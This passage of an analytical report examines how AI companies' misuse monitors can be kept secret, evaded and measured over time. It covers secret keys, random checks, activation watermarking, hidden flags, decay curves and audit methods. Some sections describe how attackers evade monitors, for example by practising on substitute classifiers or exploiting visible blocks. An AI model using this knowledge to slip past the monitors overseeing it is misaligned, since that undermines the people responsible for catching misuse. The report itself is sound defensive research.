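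Moves to open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are the hardest to observe. The September report describes no banned user who clearly moved to one afterwards, but some were already using local models. A developer in China ran one alongside Claude while building software for electronic warfare. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform used local models, so Anthropic could block the consultant from using Claude but could not switch off the finished system.

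AI companies do not receive the requests that people send to a local model, so their reports would contain few examples of banned users switching to one even if many did. Investigators can sometimes find evidence of AI use in what people produce. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined a program that criminals had written to exploit a previously unknown software flaw, and concluded with high confidence from the style of the code that an AI model had helped. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, but did not identify it.

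## Evidence on keeping detection methods secret

A company can try to slow evasion by concealing its monitor's method, the parameters or key the method uses, which cases the monitor checks, and the fact that it has raised a flag.

| What is hidden | At an airport | In a misuse monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Whether staff use a passenger profile | Whether the company uses a classifier, a probe or human reviewers |
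| Parameters or key | How much each trait counts in the profile | The classifier's weights and threshold, or a secret random number |
| Which cases are checked | Which roads have a checkpoint today | Which conversations a reviewer will read |
| The flag | Whether staff have picked out a passenger | Whether the monitor fired on a request |

The evidence best supports secret keys and unpredictable checks, because both can work even against an adversary who knows everything else about the defence. Keeping the detection method secret protects less, since people can often work out what they need from its results. A company can withhold those results by hiding its flags, but it reveals some of them whenever it blocks a request or bans an account.

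### Kerckhoffs's principle and Swire's model

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Aremu and colleagues summarise his principle as relying on a secret key instead of a hidden mechanism. A mechanism is hard to keep secret because many people have to build and use it, and replacing it after a leak is usually harder than replacing a key. Modern encryption follows this principle. Anyone can look up the RSA algorithm, for example, but reading a message encrypted with it requires the recipient's private key.

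Armies still hide their defences, often with good reason. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses a pit covered by leaves to explain why secrecy helps some defences more than others. The pit may well stop the first intruder, but it's much less likely to stop the second, who may have seen the first fall in or heard about it. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get one attempt, learn little from it, and can't tell others what they learned. Computer systems often meet none of these conditions. Even in 2001, Swire reported more than 10,000 attacks a month on US military computers.

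A hidden camera is different because an intruder can walk past it many times without learning that it's there. Swire concludes that secrecy keeps more of its value for surveillance than for barriers. A misuse monitor is like the camera when it quietly sends a conversation to an investigator, and like the pit when it blocks a request.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) bases the choice between secrecy and disclosure on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

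| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell selected defenders |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy achieves little | Open source: publish it |

Different facts about the same monitor can belong in different cells. The monitor's exact threshold belongs at the top left. The general design of its classifier probably belongs in the bottom row, since researchers have already published many similar ones. A newly discovered bypass belongs at the top right, because other companies may need to fix the same weakness before criminals hear of it.

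The model can't be used to predict how long a secret will last. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls it "semi-mathematical" because it ranks factors as high or low without assigning numbers. The missing numbers matter because, as security experts told Swire in 2001, knowledge of an attack often spread surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers followed scripts they didn't understand and got stuck when a step failed.

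AI has probably narrowed that gap. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable because AI helps criminals make sense of unusual computer systems. Its evidence is about the networks that criminals break into, not misuse monitors, but a hidden monitor also relies on being hard for outsiders to figure out.

### When a hidden rule misleads honest people

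Secrecy can also backfire because honest people respond to rules too. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the extra error that an institution suffers by hiding its rule:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the rule the institution uses, and f̂ is the rule people believe it uses. The first term is the error rate when people respond to their belief, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real rule. If the first term is larger, publishing the rule would make it more accurate.

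The earlier trust-score example shows that the price can be positive or negative. There are 100 applicants at each score from 0 to 9, and those with 5 or more are honest. Every applicant is willing to game the score to gain one point, but not two. The company can use the naive threshold of 5 or a threshold of 6, which accounts for gaming.

| Real threshold | Threshold applicants believe in | Honest refused | Malicious admitted | Correct decisions |
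|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 (published) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 5 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 6 | 7 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 (published) | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If the company allows for gaming by setting the threshold at 6, honest applicants with a score of 5 need to gain a point. If they think the threshold is 5, they don't try, and if they think it's 7, they give up. The company refuses them either way, so hiding the rule hurts it, and the price of opacity is 10 percentage points. If the company makes no allowance for gaming and sets the threshold at 5, hiding the rule helps it. The price of opacity is then minus 10 points, because only malicious applicants needed to know the rule.

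Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding a rule can turn acceptances into refusals but never the reverse. The increase in the error rate from secrecy is therefore the share of people wrongly refused because of it, minus the share rightly refused because of it. If a published rule makes mistakes on 3% of people, secrecy can correct at most those 3%. If secrecy changes the outcome for more than 6% of people, it must cause more errors than it fixes.

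One experiment tested the effect of hiding a lending rule, using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who inferred the rule from other people's results. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few results, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few results, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule. People with few social connections would tend to suffer most, because they see fewer results.

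The applicants' behaviour came from the model, so the experiment doesn't show how real borrowers would react. It also applies to only some uses of a misuse monitor. Hiding the monitor's rules does no harm when someone asks for a recipe, because they have no reason to think about the monitor, but a biologist who needs access to a restricted AI model has to work out what the company wants. Companies could reasonably publish the conditions for such access without revealing how they screen ordinary requests.

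### A secret profile with visible results

In the late 1990s the US government introduced CAPS, a computer system that used a secret profile to choose airline passengers for closer inspection. Officials said that publishing the details would make it easy to defeat. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, argue that secrecy was not enough, because passengers could tell when staff had singled them out. A group could therefore learn, without seeing the profile, which of its members the system tended to select.

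They compared CAPS with purely random selection. In both systems, staff could search 8% of passengers closely. They assumed that a close search would catch an armed attacker 75% of the time and a standard check 25% of the time. Random selection then catches

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

Under the profile system, 2% of passengers are still selected at random, and the rest of those selected are chosen by the profile. If C is the chance that the profile selects an attacker, the share of attackers caught is 26% + C/2.

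| Selection | Chance that the profile selects the attacker | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| All random | None | 29% |
| Profile, attacker typical of those it was built to find | 50% (illustrative) | 51% |
| Profile, break-even point | 6% | 29% |
| Profile, attacker it never selects | 0% | 26% |

The profile does much better than random selection against a static attacker and slightly worse against one who has learned whom it selects. Chakrabarti and Strauss also simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile accuracy and number of earlier observations. After a few observations, the profile did worse than random selection, and making it more accurate hardly changed this.

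Their conclusion that profiling is less secure than random selection is too strong. The worst-case loss is only 3 percentage points, while the gain against an unprepared attacker could be more than 20. They chose the 75% and 25% figures arbitrarily, and the real distribution of profile scores was secret. The simulation also assumes that the group has varied members and can observe selections without attracting suspicion, and that the profile does not change.

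They cite September 11 as evidence that terrorists could easily avoid the profile, because the system failed to flag the luggage of 10 of the 19 hijackers. But it did flag the other nine, or 47%, when it normally selected only 3–8% of passengers. If those flags had led to the close searches their model assumes, the system would have caught about half of such attackers. The profile seems to have contained useful information that was wasted because, at the time, a flag affected only checked luggage.

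The problem that Chakrabarti and Strauss identify remains, and it may be worse for AI companies. Testing an airport profile takes a person and a plane ticket, while an operator with thousands of accounts can see which ones the company bans. Keeping the classifier's weights secret doesn't hide the pattern of bans. Some random checks would limit the damage, since any account could then be reviewed.

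### Unpredictable checks at Los Angeles airport

Random checks can also deter people who know exactly how the system works. Los Angeles airport has more entrance roads than its police can watch. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that police used to set up one checkpoint a day in a repeating sequence, so an observer could predict the next location. In August 2007 the police began using ARMOR, software that picks locations at random but favours the more important ones.

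In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues model checkpoint placement as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. ARMOR assumes that attackers know the probability of a checkpoint at each location. It hides only which locations it has randomly selected for a particular time.

Pita and colleagues give an example with three roads and two checkpoints. Roads A and B lead to valuable targets, and C does not. The software might put the checkpoints on A and B 70% of the time, on A and C 15%, and on B and C 15%. A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C would have one 30% of the time.

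This could deter an attack. Suppose, for example, that an attacker gains 20 from a successful attack through A or B, gains 2 from one through C, and loses 5 if caught. Suppose also that a checkpoint catches every attacker who reaches it.

| Schedule for two checkpoints | Attacker's expected gain, A or B | Attacker's expected gain, C | Attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation that the attacker knows | 20 | 2 | Wait until A or B is open |
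| Random, each pair equally likely | 3.3 | −2.7 | Attack A or B |
| Random, weighted 70/15/15 | −1.25 | −0.1 | Stay away |

The police use the same number of checkpoints in every row. With the weighted schedule, the expected gain from A is 0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 5 = −1.25, so an attacker who knows the probabilities does best by staying away. An attacker who didn't know them might guess that A was usually open and try it.

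The defender can therefore gain from announcing its strategy. In another small game from the same paper, the defender gets 2 points if both sides choose at the same time. It gets 3 if it first commits to one of its two options, and 3.5 if it first commits to choosing between them with equal probability. Committing helps because it changes what the other side does, so the other side must know about the commitment.

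ARMOR has stronger support from theory than from evidence in practice. In one comparison, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six that patrolled at random with equal probabilities, but the researchers scored both using ARMOR's model of what attackers want. Taylor and colleagues also describe laboratory games in which people tried to steal treasure from guarded locations. ARMOR's schedules beat equal-probability ones whether players could see the guards' strategy perfectly, partly or not at all. The games are better evidence, though the players risked only a smaller payment.

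At the airport, police found firearms in seven stops in January 2009. Nobody knows how many they would have found under the old schedule, and a larger budget had also let them run several checkpoints at once. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that deterrence is generally impossible to measure directly, because that would require counting attacks that never happened. Television stations and newspapers covered ARMOR widely, and experts considered this publicity a benefit. This is consistent with the English case, in which vandals knew about the cameras but not which buses had them.

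Random checks would deter fewer people from misusing AI if the penalty for getting caught were small. In the example, if the penalty fell from 5 to 0.5, attacking A or B would bring an expected gain of about 2.6 even with the weighted schedule. Someone who can easily replace a banned account faces a similarly small penalty. Random review would still help the company find misuse that its classifiers miss and deter users who have more to lose, such as a business that depends on its account.

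### A secret key in an AI monitor

Aremu and colleagues have tested Kerckhoffs's principle on a misuse monitor. Their method, activation watermarking, works in three steps:

1. The company uses a secret key to generate a random direction in the space of the model's activations.
2. It fine-tunes the model so that its activations point towards that direction when it writes something harmful, and away from it otherwise.
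3. As the model answers a user, the company measures how closely the activations match the secret direction and flags the answer if the match is close enough.

The attackers in the test knew all of this except the key, and could build their own version with a different key to practise against. The table shows how often harmful answers escaped detection at a 1% false-positive rate. Its two columns give results for the same automated attack with and without practice against a monitor.

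| Monitor | Secret key | Missed when attackers ignored the monitor | Missed when attackers practised on a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | No | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | No | 88% | 79% |
| Probe | No | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | Yes | 68% | 37% |

The probe is the most useful comparison because the researchers trained it on the same data and the same layers of the model as the watermark. Attacks became more successful after practice on a separately trained probe, since both probes had learned to detect much the same thing, but less successful after practice on a watermark with the wrong key. Evasion averaged 37% across different keys, ranging from 24% to 59%.

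Keeping a classifier's weights private is a poor substitute for using a secret key. An attacker who can't see the weights can still train a classifier on similar examples and end up with one that makes similar mistakes, whereas a random key has no pattern that can be rediscovered this way.

The gain is smaller than it appears in the last column. An attacker could ignore the watermark and evade detection 68% of the time, so the fairest comparison uses the higher evasion rate in each row, which is 68% for the watermark and 88–93% for the others. The key makes practising against the monitor useless, but it doesn't make the monitor good at catching attackers who never practised.

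Practising on several keys at once did not clearly help attackers. When the researchers tried this with four keys, only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks got past all four, and 6 of those 16 also got past a fifth. That 6-in-16 rate is about the same as the rate after practising on one key, though 16 attacks are too few to rule out a moderate advantage.

Fine-tuning the model to install the secret key lowered its score on a coding test by 2.2 percentage points and on two mathematics tests by 1.3 and 1.7 points. If the key leaked, attackers could practise on the real detector, and the company would have to fine-tune the model again to install a new key, which is much slower than changing a password.

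The results also depend on the assumption that attackers can send the model unlimited requests but cannot query the deployed detector or see which answers it flags. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can see the flags. The assumption suits a monitor that silently records misuse for later review, but not one that blocks answers, because blocking shows attackers which answers were flagged.

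### What publication changes

The best observational evidence on disclosure concerns software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack tended to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The total volume of attacks did not change.

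Limited disclosure therefore seems to have delayed attacks without reducing their number. The delay is of little value unless defenders use it to fix the flaw. The effect of full disclosure was larger when many flaws were disclosed at once, perhaps because attackers targeted periods when security staff were busy. The study did not randomly assign flaws to limited or full disclosure, so the flaws in the two groups may have differed. It also concerns published weaknesses, and an attacker can learn much more from those than from a general description of a monitor.

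Secrecy can also stop outsiders from finding weaknesses before criminals do. UC San Diego describes a study of the Secure 1000, a body scanner that US airports used until 2013. The government had tested it in secret. Despite this secrecy, independent researchers later bought a surplus machine on eBay and found that it did not resist attackers who studied it and adapted. By then, the scanners were going to jails and courthouses, and the secret tests had given buyers false confidence.

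Anthropic's public challenge, in which participants found a universal jailbreak within a week, shows the benefit of outside testing for AI monitors. A company can get some of this benefit without publishing everything by giving selected testers access under confidentiality agreements, but outsiders must then trust the company's choice of testers and its account of their findings.

Companies also have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to security. Swire argues that firms with monopoly power, and government agencies that don't face market pressure, tend to keep more secret than is good for society. An AI company that reveals how often its monitor fails may lose customers or invite lawsuits. If it keeps the failure rate secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting the public or its reputation.

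AI companies already publish much about their detection methods. Aremu and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe their classifier systems openly, and that anyone can download the most widely used open monitors. Google and Anthropic have also published designs, costs and test results for probes. Outsiders don't know what share of real misuse the monitors miss. An overall figure would help customers and regulators judge a monitor, and attackers would learn little from it about how to evade detection. A breakdown by type of request would be more dangerous, since attackers could use it to find the monitor's weakest areas.

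Secrecy also slows cooperation between defenders. Swire argues that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, there is no way to inform only the trustworthy ones, and no authority can make them all update their defences. The largest AI companies are few enough to warn one another privately, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the influence operation in Kenya. Private warnings are less likely to reach the many smaller firms that run open-weight models. Anthropic says it publishes its case studies partly to help other developers recognise similar behaviour, though malicious users can read them too.

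### Hiding that a flag was raised

A monitor's verdicts can reveal what its operator has tried to keep secret. Suppose each harmful request has a 37% chance of escaping detection, as in the watermark test, and the attempts are independent. An attacker whose requests are visibly blocked can keep trying until one gets through, but if the monitor flags requests silently, the attacker has to avoid a flag on every attempt.

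| Harmful requests sent | Visible blocks: chance that at least one gets through | Silent flags: chance that none is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 75% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 0.7% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both columns, but repeated attempts help the attacker when blocks are visible and the investigator when flags are silent. Both effects would be weaker if the attempts were similar to one another.

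However, the silent monitor in this example lets the user receive every harmful answer. That may be acceptable for a suspected spammer, whom the company can ban the next day, but not for someone asking how to make a biological weapon. A company therefore has to block the most dangerous requests immediately, and for those it needs a monitor that stays accurate even when users can see what it blocks.

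Intelligence agencies have long faced the same choice between using information and protecting its source. In the First World War, British codebreakers read a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted to show it to the Americans without revealing to Germany that they could read its messages. According to Swire, they made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. The telegram helped bring the United States into the war, and Britain went on reading German messages.

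An AI company could similarly make it harder for users to tell what got them flagged, for example by waiting before it bans an account or by banning many accounts together. Facebook disguised some of its responses to spammers for this reason. Delays give users more time to do harm, and nobody has published a measurement of how much longer they keep an AI monitor accurate. Delays would probably help most against people who test a monitor systematically, such as the Russian-linked group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware.

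Silent monitoring also makes mistakes harder to correct. Aremu and colleagues warn that hidden detectors could enforce rules that users might want to contest. The users who persuaded Anthropic to overturn their bans could appeal because they knew they had been banned. When a silent monitor wrongly flags someone, that person doesn't know there is anything to appeal, and the company loses one of its few sources of evidence about false positives.

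## Estimating how fast a monitor decays

To decide how often to retrain a monitor, a company has to estimate how quickly the monitor's detection rate would fall without retraining. None of the evidence so far measures this directly for an AI misuse monitor in real use. A company can still use a simple curve to identify the numbers it would need and see how much the estimate depends on each.

### The decay curve

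Suppose a company leaves a monitor unchanged and holds its false-positive rate constant. The share of harmful cases the monitor catches after t days is then

d(t) = d_min + (d₀ − d_min) × e^(−λt)

- d₀ is the share it catches on the day of deployment.
- d_min is the share it would still catch after adversaries had adapted as far as they ever will. It includes careless users and misuse that is hard to disguise.
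- λ is the decay rate. If λ is 0.023 per day, the monitor loses about 2.3% of its remaining losable detection each day.

The half-life is ln 2/λ, or about 0.693/λ. The curve assumes that every adversary who will eventually evade the monitor has the same chance of learning how on any given day, whatever the others do.

If d₀ is 90%, d_min is 30% and the half-life is 30 days, the monitor catches 60% of harmful cases after 30 days, 45% after 60 and 37.5% after 90. In the first half-life it loses 30 percentage points, half of the 60 it will eventually lose.

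### Retraining and concealment

If the company retrains every T days, and each retraining fully restores d₀, average detection is

d_min + (d₀ − d_min) × (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

The table keeps the illustrative values of 90% and 30% and varies the half-life.

| Half-life | Average detection, retraining every 90 days | Average detection, retraining every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 37% | 49% |
| 30 days | 55% | 73% |
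| 60 days | 67% | 81% |
| 180 days | 81% | 87% |

If the half-life is 30 days, retraining monthly instead of quarterly raises average detection from 55% to 73%. If concealment doubled the half-life to 60 days and the company still retrained quarterly, the average would be 67%. Retraining every 45 days without concealment would give the same result, because the average depends only on the ratio of the retraining interval to the half-life. In this example, concealment would raise average detection as much as about four extra retrainings a year. No study has shown that concealment doubles the half-life of a misuse monitor.

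The assumption that retraining fully restores d₀ may be too optimistic, since adversaries keep what they have learned. If each retraining restored detection only to 75%, average detection under monthly retraining would be 62% instead of 73%. The half-life would also shrink if adversaries became faster at evading new versions. With a 10-day half-life, monthly retraining would do no better than quarterly retraining does with a 30-day half-life.

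The best interval also depends on costs. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) look for the schedule that minimises the combined cost of retraining and errors. Suppose a service has 10 harmful cases a day and its monitor has a half-life of 30 days. The table gives the total daily cost, using the harm from one missed case as the unit.

| Retraining interval | Daily cost if one retraining costs as much as 60 missed cases | Daily cost if it costs as much as 6 |
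|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 30 days | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 10 days | 7.6 | 2.2 |

Of these three intervals, 30 days is best in the first scenario and 10 days is best in the second, where each missed case does ten times as much harm relative to the cost of retraining.

Regol and colleagues forecast how current and future versions of a model will perform from the records of earlier versions, without assuming a particular decay curve. A company typically has at most 20 such records. On seven datasets, their method did better than existing methods, including some that retrain whenever the data shift. Those shift-based methods retrained far too often when retraining was expensive. But any forecast based on past performance would be less reliable against a new evasion method.

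### When the curve has the wrong shape

Detection can collapse in a day if someone shares a bypass. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreak detector retrained weekly caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the main dataset, but only 10% and 14% of successful attacks from two automated methods absent from that dataset. If a monitor's detection rate drops from 90% to 30% on day 30 of a 90-day interval, it averages 50% over the interval. If the drop comes on day 80, it averages 83%. The average depends on when a single person finds a bypass, so past intervals are a poor guide to the next.

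A long period with no drop in the detection rate can be just as misleading. *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that detection falls because the scores a detector gives to malware decline over time. Suppose malicious accounts score 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and scores fall by 0.05 a month. The monitor would miss nothing for eight months and then miss a great deal. A company that tracked the scores would see the decline months before the detection rate fell.

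The curve also fits poorly when adversaries give up. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 malicious users, and 80 of those 90 quit for good. The monitor now catches 10 of the remaining 20, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 50%, but it still misses 10 users. A company should therefore estimate both the number and the share of malicious users its monitor misses.

The choice of model can determine how fast adversaries seem to respond. Enders and Sandler fitted two models to the same counts of fatal terrorist attacks. The first allowed an abrupt change when airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, and it showed fatal attacks rising almost immediately by nearly eight per quarter. The second allowed the average to change smoothly, and it showed attacks rising until the third quarter of 1976. If metal detectors caused that whole rise, the response took more than three years and added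 14 attacks per quarter. Fitting an exponential curve to a few detection rates raises the same problem.

### Measuring missed cases

An audit can find cases the monitor missed if it randomly samples accounts or conversations, whether or not the monitor flagged them. Pinterest has run such audits daily for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples the content people viewed each day, has a language model label it, and has experts check the quality of the labels. Using a model cut costs by more than 90% compared with human review alone.

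Simple random sampling is inefficient when misuse is rare. If a monitor has missed 10 malicious accounts among 1,000,000, a random audit of 10,000 accounts has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Pinterest therefore gives risky-looking and widely viewed content a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this in the estimate.

Suppose an AI company reviews one in 10 of its 10,000 riskiest-looking accounts and one in 1,000 of the other 990,000. If it finds four missed malicious accounts in the first group and none in the second, it estimates that the monitor missed 40. Finding just one in the second group would raise the estimate to 1,040. Adversaries who have learned to look harmless will mostly be in the second group, so the audit estimates their number least precisely.

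Labelling errors are another difficulty. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views involve forbidden content, and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless views, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. They correct for such errors with the formula

true rate = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

where f is the labeller's false-positive rate and r is its true-positive rate. The correction is fragile when misuse is very rare. Suppose a perfectly sensitive labeller marks 0.11% of accounts as malicious. If f is 0.10%, the true rate is about 0.01%, but if f is 0.09%, the true rate is twice as high. People would need to confirm the labeller's positives.

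Anthropic ran a much larger retrospective search after learning that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people generated 133 million exchanges there in eleven months. Claude Sonnet 5 later checked every message they sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

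Estimating how many harmful exchanges Claude missed would require people to review transcripts it had not flagged, and The Next Web mentions no such review. Even a large review would have left a lot of uncertainty. If staff had read 3,000 random unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, they could have been 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 was harmful. Out of 133 million exchanges, that would still allow for up to about 133,000 harmful ones.

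**Planted cases.** A company can also submit its own harmful cases and count how many the monitor catches. Fraud researchers have used a similar method to estimate how much of a criminal market they could see. In *Discovering Phishing Dropboxes Using Email Metadata*, Moore and Clayton entered fake login details on 170 websites that impersonated PayPal. One email provider's records showed that 28 of the sites, about 16%, sent the details to accounts there. From this share, they estimated that at most 120–160 criminals were running such attacks on PayPal in July 2012. The estimate assumes that criminals who used this provider were otherwise typical.

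If a monitor catches 150 of 200 planted cases, its detection rate for cases of that kind is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69–81%. But repeating the same 200 cases every month would not measure decay, because an unchanged monitor gives unchanged cases the same scores. The company needs new cases that reflect what adversaries currently do. If the new cases are realistic, the drop in detection rate from the old cases to the new ones measures how much detection the monitor has lost.

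**Capture–recapture.** Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Two monitors that check the same accounts can serve as the two catches. If they flag n₁ and n₂ harmful accounts, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂/m

Suppose the first monitor flags 120 harmful accounts and the second flags 80, with 40 flagged by both. The first monitor found half of the accounts that the second found, so if the two are independent, it probably found half of all harmful accounts. The formula gives a total of 120 × 80/40 = 240 harmful accounts, of which both monitors missed 80. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a standard variance formula that gives a range of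 about 200 to 280 for the total, allowing only for chance.

Whether the two monitors' detections are independent is a much bigger worry than random error. If the same adversaries tend to evade both monitors, the true total is higher than 240 and the first monitor's detection rate is below 50%. The method can also miss decay entirely. Suppose half of the 240 adversaries learn to evade both monitors and the rest don't change. The monitors now flag 60 and 40 accounts, with 20 in common. The formula still gives the first monitor a detection rate of 50%, but the true rate has fallen to 25%.

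False flags cause the opposite error. If 20 of each monitor's flags in the original example were mistakes, and the monitors had no mistaken flags in common, the true total would be 100 × 60/40 = 150 and the first monitor's detection rate would be 67%. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) reports a simulation with 500 true cases in which a classic formula gave an average estimate of about 697 and a corrected one gave 499.

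*Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied capture–recapture to two major lists of phishing sites, and warned that a meaningful estimate must account for complex relationships between the criminals and their sites. AI companies would face similar complications. Anthropic already runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, which could supply a second list of detected cases. But two classifiers from one company are likely to miss some of the same jailbreaks. Anthropic also uses *Clio*, a tool that reveals patterns across many conversations, to find where its classifiers flag too few of them. Clio's results could suggest where to audit, but they do not give a detection rate.

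A random audit makes a better second list, because chance alone decides which accounts it includes. Doerfler and colleagues use this design to count breast cancer recurrences, combining hospital reports with a random sample of 200 patients. The estimated total is

N = F + A/ψ

where F is the number of harmful accounts the monitor flagged, A is the number that only the audit found, and ψ is the share of accounts audited. If the monitor flags 120 and an audit of 10% of accounts finds 12 more, the total is again 240. With only 12 extra discoveries, however, the monitor's detection rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 68%. Monthly audits of this size could easily miss a fall from 60% to 45%.

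*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets conditions for such a sample. Selection must be independent of the first list, nearly everyone selected must be reachable, and the test must be accurate. When auditing a misuse monitor, reviewers should not see its flags, and the sample must include accounts the company has already banned. Reviewers must also be able to recognise well-disguised misuse, or the audit will miss the same people the monitor misses.

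### What existing evidence can supply

A monitor's half-life is hard to estimate, even from the best dated record of AI jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate fell from 99.8% to 94.5%.

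Those two figures imply a half-life of about eight months if d_min is 90%, but more than six and a half years if d_min is 30%. The detector's performance had not fallen far enough to show where the decline would stop. A company would need at least three well-separated measurements to estimate d₀, d_min and λ, and more to check whether the curve has the right shape.

Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it, so they measured ordinary drift. The speed of that drift partly depends on their assumptions too, because they generated 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts by sampling from a website according to users' votes.

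The table lists what each body of evidence can contribute to the curve.

| Quantity | Terrorism and armed conflict | Malware and software security | AI monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial detection, d₀ | No estimate; attack counts omit many foiled attempts | 98% for one Android detector | 99.8% for one jailbreak detector |
| Eventual detection, d_min | No estimate | About 36% for the same detector, if it had stopped declining | 7–21% for three monitors after attackers practised, which may not be the floor |
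| Half-life | No estimate; some skilled groups responded within about a year | Roughly 15–20 months for the same detector, which nobody was targeting | No reliable estimate |
| Recovery after retraining | New equipment may have kept bombs' success rate stable | Monthly retraining raised average detection of Windows malware from 57% to 87% | Weekly or monthly retraining kept jailbreak detection at 99.7% |
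| Effect of concealment on half-life | One group took longer to respond when it could not tell why its bombs failed | Limited disclosure delayed attacks on software flaws | A secret key reduced evasion, but nobody measured how long the benefit lasted |

The figures come from different systems and different kinds of change, so a company should not simply take one number from each row. The initial detection rates are also probably higher than they would be in real use. Pramod and colleagues warn that benchmark results are likely to overstate safety, since real adversaries can always try something new.

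Readers can also easily take the wrong half-life from the terrorism studies. In one of Enders and Sandler's equations, 40.6% of a change in fatal attacks carries over to the next quarter, which implies a half-life of about ten weeks. That is the time the number of attacks takes to move halfway to a new level, not the time a security measure takes to lose half its effectiveness.

Until a company has its own measurements, it would do better to plan for a range of half-lives than for a single value. In the illustrative table, monthly retraining gives an average detection rate of 87% if the half-life is 180 days and 49% if it is seven days. A company that could not accept 49% would need a second safeguard or a much faster way to update the monitor.

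### Limits on transferring estimates to AI

Rewording a request is far easier for a chatbot user than acquiring new equipment or skills is for an armed group, and feedback usually comes faster too. If learning to evade a monitor takes 100 attempts, it takes nearly two years at one attempt a week but less than two hours at one a minute. Estimates measured in attempts might therefore transfer better to AI monitors than estimates measured in months, but historical records seldom include the number of attempts.

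Automation makes old timings even less reliable. The Russian-linked group, for example, rebuilt its malware automatically. In another case Anthropic describes, attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. A monitor retrained monthly could be accurate on average and still fail to stop an operation that begins and ends in one afternoon.

A monitor may decay more slowly when users have more alternative providers. A user who can easily move to a competitor has little reason to learn how to evade the first company's monitor, so that monitor may stay accurate for a long time while the misuse continues elsewhere. If competitors then adopted equally strong monitors, more people would have a reason to study all of them, and the first monitor's half-life could shorten even if the monitor itself had not changed.

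Finally, detection rates count every missed case equally. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a study of phishing attacks, found that a small group of highly successful campaigns accounted for 89% of victims. A monitor could catch 90 of every 100 campaigns and still protect few people if the other 10 included the most successful ones. The average campaign also lasted 21 hours from start to last victim, so detection the next day would often come too late.

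For common fraud, a company can weight each case by its likely harm and still use an average. For biological weapons, one missed case could matter more than everything the monitor catches, so the company should plan around the lowest point before each retraining (37.5% in the illustrative quarterly schedule) rather than the average (55%).
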